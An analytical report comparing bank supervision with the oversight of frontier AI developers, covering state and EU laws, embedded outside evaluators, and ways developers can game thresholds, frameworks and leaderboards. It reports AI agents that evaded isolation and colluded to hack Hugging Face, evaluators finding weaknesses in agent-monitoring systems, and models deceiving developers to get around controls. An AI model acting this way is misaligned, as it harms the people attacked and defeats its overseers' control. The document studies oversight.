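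However, the total number of job moves can hide favours by individuals. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked for such favours among American patent examiners, whose decisions are easier to compare, and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. A patent examiner decides alone on an application, while a bank's rating passes through several committees. A bank supervisor therefore has less power to do favours for a future employer, but can still choose not to ask a question, which no committee would see.

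Cultural capture is harder to measure. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. Staff he interviewed described too much deference to banks, and one recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors used the managers' term "operational" for a shortfall of many billions. This looks like the same deference, but it could also have been inexperience, which would call for a different remedy.

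### What the remedies cost

Agencies already rotate supervisors to limit cultural capture. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that auditors of factories recorded fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before. This supports rotation, but a team loses knowledge when its members rotate out. With a five-year limit, a team of 12 must replace two or three people every year even if nobody resigns. Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of changing a whole team at once, so agencies do better to stagger the moves.

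Cooling-off periods are meant to keep job offers from influencing supervisors. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait one year after leaving the government before working for a bank they recently examined. This targets the kind of favour that the patent study found, though examiners can still join a different bank. There is little direct evidence that such bans make supervisors stricter. A longer ban would also make it harder to recruit people with skills that banks value, and the reviews of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both blamed a lack of experienced staff.

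The case for horizontal reviews is stronger. Silicon Valley Bank first took part in the large-bank liquidity review in early 2023. The reviewers challenged the bank's assumption that many depositors would wait more than 30 days before leaving in a crisis. In the worst case they considered, another $27 billion would leave within the 30 days. They were preparing to recommend an urgent finding when the bank failed. They had found the right problem, but at least a year too late. Horizontal reviews also require many staff and can push banks towards identical procedures when a bank's own method may work as well.

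Overlapping agencies give a second set of officials the chance to object. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compared federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and states with more lenient regulators tended to have more bank failures. A second agency can therefore correct the first if it has different incentives. But Silicon Valley Bank's federal and state supervisors mostly issued ratings jointly, and having to agree on the enforcement draft added to the delay.

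Outside review could find problems that an agency's own checks miss. From 2019 to 2022, Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of large and regional banks "strong" or "effective" every year. Some of these staff had helped decide the banks' ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own work. The inspector general is more independent, but the law requires a review only after a failure that costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. Reviewing a few healthy banks each year would catch mistakes earlier and show what supervisors do well. These reviews would take staff time, and supervisors might spend more time defending their decisions in writing.

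In 2024, GAO made the more modest proposal that agencies set clearer procedures for escalating concerns. Tarullo suggests naming who must decide and by what date. This would require few resources and would have been useful in San Francisco, where the draft agreement had no deadline. It would not help a supervisor who had missed the problem.

### The American cutbacks of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the American agencies have moved towards less supervision. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by 30%. The cut did not cover the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most bank examiners. Staffing had already fallen behind the industry. Between 2016 and 2022, banks' assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount across the country fell by 3%.

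The agencies have also narrowed the grounds for criticising a bank. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to define an unsafe practice mainly as one likely to materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, but its own new standard for findings is similar. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are rated deficient, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In April 2026 it began requiring specific approval for every horizontal review.

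Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, argues that examiners had spent too much time on processes and documentation. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives this argument some support, since supervisors wrote at length about governance while the bank's losses grew. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides for a conference held with the large banks' trade association, lists other reasons for the changes: financial measures are less subjective and more consistent than an examiner's opinion of a bank's culture, and fewer examinations mean less duplication.

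The same slides also give the critics' reply, which is that poor controls can be an early warning, delay makes failures more severe, and judgement depends on experienced people who are hard to replace. Tarullo agrees with the agencies that some findings were petty, but calls the limit to material financial risks "badly misguided", because good ratios can mislead.

The Silicon Valley Bank case favours the critics' argument. The November 2021 findings were largely about process, such as the design of the bank's stress test. The bank rebuilt the test in response, and the new version exposed the shortage of cash. A supervisor who first had to show likely financial harm might never have asked for the new test. Under the new ratings, the bank's holding company would also have kept its "well managed" status in August 2022, because governance and controls was its only deficient category. The agencies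 now ask for more evidence before a finding, which formalises the caution that the Federal Reserve's review blamed for part of the delay.

A later administration could reverse these policies, but it might find it harder to insulate supervisors from politics. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the ruling to cover the FDIC and the Comptroller too, though the Court appears to have exempted the Federal Reserve. Officials whom a president can dismiss freely have less reason to restrain lending in a boom, when restraint is least popular and the loans that will later fail are still being repaid on time.

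## How closely are frontier AI developers watched today?

As of December 2026, no government official watches a frontier AI developer the way a dedicated team watches a large bank. American state laws require developers to publish documents and report accidents. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and order changes, but the law doesn't require it to follow any one company continuously. Outside evaluators have seen more of the developers' internal systems than any of these officials are known to have seen, but they need an invitation from the developer and can't order it to do anything.

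### What the laws require

Most of the laws rely on a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires one from developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow the framework and report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

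*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. So far, the verification is less developed. The most useful provision for an official is probably the one on internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in research and operations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, notes that developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The summary is written for California's officials, who do not receive the reports a developer writes for its own board. SB 53 also gives them no standing right to visit the developer or question the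 staff who wrote the summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers above the same revenue threshold. They will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that will oversee them is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Unlike the department's bank examiners, the office will work mainly from registrations and filed reports.

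Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. The developer chooses the auditor. An auditor might find that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but yearly audits are infrequent in an industry where companies release new models every few weeks.

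The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations are presumed to pose. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents and source code, and test a model or appoint experts to test it. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or recall the model. Fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Charnock and colleagues note that this code calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models.

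Of all these arrangements, the AI Office's powers come closest to the two elements of supervision that Wills describes, access to non-public information and discretion to act on it. But the Office may test a model only if the documents leave doubts about compliance or it is investigating a systemic risk, and each request must state its purpose. The Office would have trouble formally asking a manager how they got comfortable with a decision just because the answer might be interesting, as a bank supervisor can.

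| Arrangement | When officials learn something | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Every three months on internal use; within 15 days of an incident | Published framework, summaries, incident reports | Seek fines of up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Within 72 hours of an incident | Published framework, registration, incident reports | Seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
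| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yearly audits from 2028 | Published framework and audit results | Enforce the law; the auditor can't order changes |
| EU AI Office | When it asks, and after serious incidents | Documents, the model and, if needed, its source code | Require changes, restrict or recall a model, fine up to 3% of turnover |
| US federal testing | Before a major release | The model, if the developer agrees | Little on paper, though officials have delayed releases |

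Officials can also investigate after something has gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to answer questions, has opened an industry-wide inquiry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, with the attorney general alleging 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Both proceedings may produce a great deal of information, but a supervisor can ask for information before there are grounds for a lawsuit.

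### Federal review before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works at OpenAI, argued in *What Should Be Done*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the order really created a licensing system. That month the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get permission. The complaint is reasonable, although his employer had a model awaiting approval.

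The restrictions did not last. By September the White House wanted the industry to police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). One official said that companies worried about their models had every right to "throttle" them. In November, Anthropic released a later version of Fable for general use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, and says CAISI found two security flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products. But Ball writes that in 2026 senior officials fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the time the government was deciding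 what to do about the new models.

For a few weeks, federal officials exercised more power over developers than a bank supervisor normally uses in years, with no published standard for when to use it and few experts to advise them. Review before release also can't catch what happens while developers use their models internally, which they sometimes do for months before release.

### The first evaluators inside

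An embedded assessment is a review by outside evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human help. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about, and that METR considered one of them very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure.

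That is good evidence for letting evaluators in. But one person examined only part of one system, and a second visit was only tentatively planned. Unlike a bank examiner, the evaluator was there at the developer's invitation.

METR did something closer to a horizontal review at about the same time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether developers' internal agents could start running without human knowledge or permission, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered the same detailed questionnaire and revealed unpublished information about internal use and monitoring. Unlike a regulator, which can require every firm to take part in a horizontal review, METR could include only the four that agreed.

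The next two assessments took place at OpenAI and overlapped. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They again found weaknesses, which they described to OpenAI in a 61-page report and to the public in a broad summary in October. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. A bank supervisor would have kept the findings open until someone had verified that the flaws were fixed.

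### Six days at OpenAI

The other assessment followed an accident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood to study the agents' behavior.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the terms of the investigation. OpenAI planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, then invited it back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its own investigation of the affair and its plans to prevent another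 one. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts, OpenAI covered the wider story in its own 37-page report. METR's team did not see that report before publication.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, each of them extremely long. If all three people had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had

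(3 × 6 × 8 × 60) ÷ 1,300 ≈ 6.6 minutes

per transcript. They therefore handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues.

OpenAI acted fairly well in some respects. Although it didn't have to, it extended the visits because the evaluators had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, and it gave them a more complete set of transcripts for the last one. But METR, to its credit, also disclosed that relying on invitations had put pressure on its staff. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next accident, whereas a bank examiner returns the next year whether or not the bank liked the last visit. METR's staff write that this concern affected their judgement calls about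 drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

In its longest completed review, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From mid-August to late October, METR's staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

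Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details would help competitors speed up too. The redactions protect Anthropic's business and, by its account, everyone else's safety, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Bank supervisors' findings are also confidential, but a public official has seen everything and can act on it.

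The same visit led to a disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report, which had assessed the danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A bank supervisor could have turned such a disagreement into a formal finding with a deadline. METR could only publish its view and leave Anthropic to decide what to do about it.

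### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to hosting outside evaluators who could verify that it was keeping its word. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that they could publish their findings, and that Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

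Anthropic has since started to act on this, and by mid-October it had agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners weakens its case. Supervisory teams at the largest banks have been several times that size, though Anthropic employs far fewer people than those banks. Krell is still right that six evaluators with employee-level access will receive as many documents as an employee does and leave many of them unread.

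Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had a similar conflict of interest, and it's hard to see why a developer would recreate it when nonprofits were offering to cover their own costs.

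The nonprofits also have ties to the developers. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Some such ties are unavoidable because the field is small. Working inside the company may affect auditors' independence more. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks among the staff was a recipe for "cultural capture".

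That autumn, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent outside assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary. Refusing an assessment may be embarrassing, but the accord gives no official the power to enter a developer's offices or to reject an assessment as too narrow.

### What OpenAI signed in November

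On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and linked them to the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees tell them, or they must establish it independently, before they publish it |
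| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One run; a broader review of monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

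These are serious organisations examining serious questions, and no law forced OpenAI to let them in. But they have much less access than an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which staff they can speak to. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

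OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is a useful protection. Still, comparing several people's answers to the same question works much less well if the company picks the people.

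The most important criticism seems to come from Mowshowitz, who says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Each addresses a technical question that OpenAI has agreed to have examined. A supervisor would want those answers too, but would first ask whether the company keeps the promises in its framework.

### The dismissed researchers

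The agreements came soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The two sides stress different aspects of the dismissals. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI dismissed the researchers for sharing information improperly while collaborating with outsiders on safety. On that account, the issue was confidentiality, which any company that hosts evaluators has to protect.

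The three researchers say that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, writes that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

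Neither account establishes whether the dismissals were fair, since that depends on what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Fair or not, the dismissals may have the same effect on other staff, because an employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to share will probably say less to the next evaluator. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company about a serious danger, but that list doesn't include invited evaluators.

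### GovAI's design

Charnock and colleagues published the most detailed plan for embedded assessments in September, nine days after Amodei's essay. They want evaluators to cover at least three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models remain aligned, meaning that they behave as the developer intends. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. They could ask for anything else they needed, and a developer that refused would have to give a specific reason.

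The paper argues for continuous assessments rather than fixed visits, because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a conclusion soon goes out of date. A predictable schedule also gives a developer time to tidy up, and a developer free to choose the date may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, the paper allows for regular reviews as a stopgap, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

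Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response to evaluators' concerns. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the system matured, they would also go to a government agency if nothing else had worked. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress.

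No arrangement in place by December 2026 is known to meet all of these requirements. Anthropic's promise of ongoing access comes closest. It would give a dedicated team most of what it needs to understand a company, including time, familiarity and people to talk to. OpenAI's agreements are closer to the fixed visits that the paper treats as second best.

Even with good access, an invited evaluator lacks a supervisor's legal power, because the developer can end the invitation and ignore the advice. The paper mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings came out, as one way to reassure nervous companies. The effect of its last step, escalation to government, therefore depends on which government receives the warning. The EU's AI Office could use a warning from evaluators to demand documents and, if the risk proved serious, order changes. An official in Washington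 would have no comparable statute to use and might have to ask the company to cooperate voluntarily.

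## What can AI developers game in the rules they face?

AI developers could satisfy most of the rules they face without making their models any safer, because they largely control the surrogate measures in those rules. There is much less public evidence that they have done so. The clearest case of gaming involves a commercial leaderboard, where no safety law applied. Disputes about safety frameworks are harder to judge because the companies write the frameworks themselves.

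### Counting computing power

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's threshold is 10²⁵. The number of operations is a proxy for what a model can do, since for years the models trained with the most operations were usually the most capable.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the link between training compute and ability was already weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has longer to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Operations that a model uses while answering questions don't count towards a training threshold. A developer could therefore get dangerous abilities out of a model below the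 threshold by letting it reason for longer or by running hundreds of copies together.

The count itself is also open to argument. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using text that another model wrote, and that writing the text took 3 × 10²⁵ more. The total is

9 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

which is above the Californian threshold, but the model is below it if only the training counts. The EU's AI Act includes the work of generating such text. For American rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan list this as one of many questions that legislators would have to settle. Another is whether to count a training run that fails and has to start again. They warn that states may give different answers, and that developers will have a reason to keep their models just below the line.

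There is no public evidence that a developer has done this on purpose. Small models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI had a good reason to build o1-mini regardless of the law. A company that has already trained one model above the threshold would also gain little by keeping another below it, because California would still treat the company as a frontier developer. It would avoid only the duties that apply to each model separately.

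SB 53's strictest duties also depend on a developer's annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by splitting itself into smaller companies. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory that spent billions of dollars on research and sold nothing would be exempt from those duties.

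### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators therefore approve individual drugs but oversee whole banks. An AI developer is more like a bank, since the danger from a model also depends on who can steal it, which tools it can use and what other models it works with.

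As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such a company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. A developer would then gain nothing by calling a new model a minor update. They reject the idea of regulating a model once it shows dangerous abilities, because developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

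A company could try to stay below a regulatory threshold by dividing its research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that an attempt would be obvious because only a few companies are at the frontier. They have a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models made by companies below the threshold. They concede that regulating large developers would not be enough in that case.

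Their proposal would make it harder to escape regulation. It would do less to prevent gaming by the companies it covers, because officials would still need a way to check whether a developer was managing its risks. SB 53 already does part of what they propose. A company becomes subject to it by training a large model, but its duties then concern the whole organisation.

### Testing before release

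Most outside evaluators have tested a snapshot of a model through an external interface before its release, as Charnock and colleagues describe. A developer could pass such a test and then update the model, connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer, so that the result would be accurate only for a version no longer in use.

Tests for dangerous abilities also create an unusual incentive. In most exams the candidate wants a high score, but a developer may prefer its model to do badly on a test of whether it can help to build a weapon. The easiest way to get a low score is to make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who lets it try each task once will record a score of 5%. A criminal who can try 50 times, and can tell when the model has succeeded, has a chance of

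1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, and a developer that reported only the first would not be lying. An honest developer with a small testing budget might report the same number, which makes this kind of gaming very hard to prove.

### What happens before release

In California, a developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before deploying it. A model that the company uses only in its own research may therefore go without a public report for months. This can happen even if the developer is not trying to avoid the rule, because developers have good commercial reasons to use their best models internally first. Delaying a product only to avoid publishing a report would usually cost more than publishing it.

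A state official told a hearing in August that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test at OpenAI, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions, summarised by Regulatory Oversight (2025), help explain why. A loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls must be reported only if it does so outside testing and significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

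Legislators had narrowed these definitions before the law passed, so OpenAI did not have to game them to stay outside them. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and kept assessments of internal use out of public view. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Firms that can influence a rule as it is written have less need to game it later.

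Evasion alone doesn't explain OpenAI's later behaviour, however. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, news reports described claims under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but none under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it had acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had identified.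 If the state proves that OpenAI misled the public, that would be deception, a more serious charge than exploiting a narrow definition.

### An alleged breach of a framework

SB 53 relies on frameworks that developers write themselves, and this led to a first public dispute about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

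OpenAI denied any breach, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy. It also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had to rely on proxies.

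Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegation.

OpenAI wrote the requirement, interpreted it and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. The company could therefore have adjusted the rule to suit a model it wanted to sell. A sentence drafted carelessly two years earlier would have led to the same outcome. Drafts of the framework or internal messages from the weeks before the release might show which happened, but neither is public.

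### When a developer rewrites its promises

Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken its framework openly, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment. The policy now lists the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, more ambitious steps it recommends for the whole industry.

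Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. For instance, its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also thought it might be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone, and that the American government had become less interested in safety rules. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

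Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. That would have been gaming in the sense used here. By its own account, Anthropic dropped the promise rather than pretend to keep it. It also added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, which gives outsiders more to examine.

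Critics still have good reason to object. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are moving fast, but Anthropic decided under those conditions that it could no longer keep its own. Its new safety goals are public, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly walking back their commitments. Anthropic announced its change openly, but that doesn't make the weakened promise protect the public any better.

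An earlier revision looks more suspicious. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its next security level had to stop from stealing a model, and eight days later it announced that it was applying that level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute. The timing supports him, but employees with deep access to a company's systems are among the hardest thieves to stop, so Anthropic may have honestly concluded that it had promised too much. Supervisors could judge Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumption about deposits more easily, because they could compare it with what depositors had done.

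Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If several developers have such clauses, the least careful of them could set the standard for the others.

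A company whose products change every few weeks may well need to update its plans often, so frequent revision is not by itself evidence of bad faith. Anthropic's list of versions shows four between February and May 2026. But frequent revision makes enforcement harder, because an official has to establish which version applied on the day of an alleged breach. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy may also have no legal force, because the company addresses the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

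### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. By early 2025, journalists, investors and developers paid close attention to the rankings, although no law required anyone to take part.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and have only the released version appear on the leaderboard. By their count, Meta tested 27 private models between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

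Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if every version is equally good. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. To test this in practice, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

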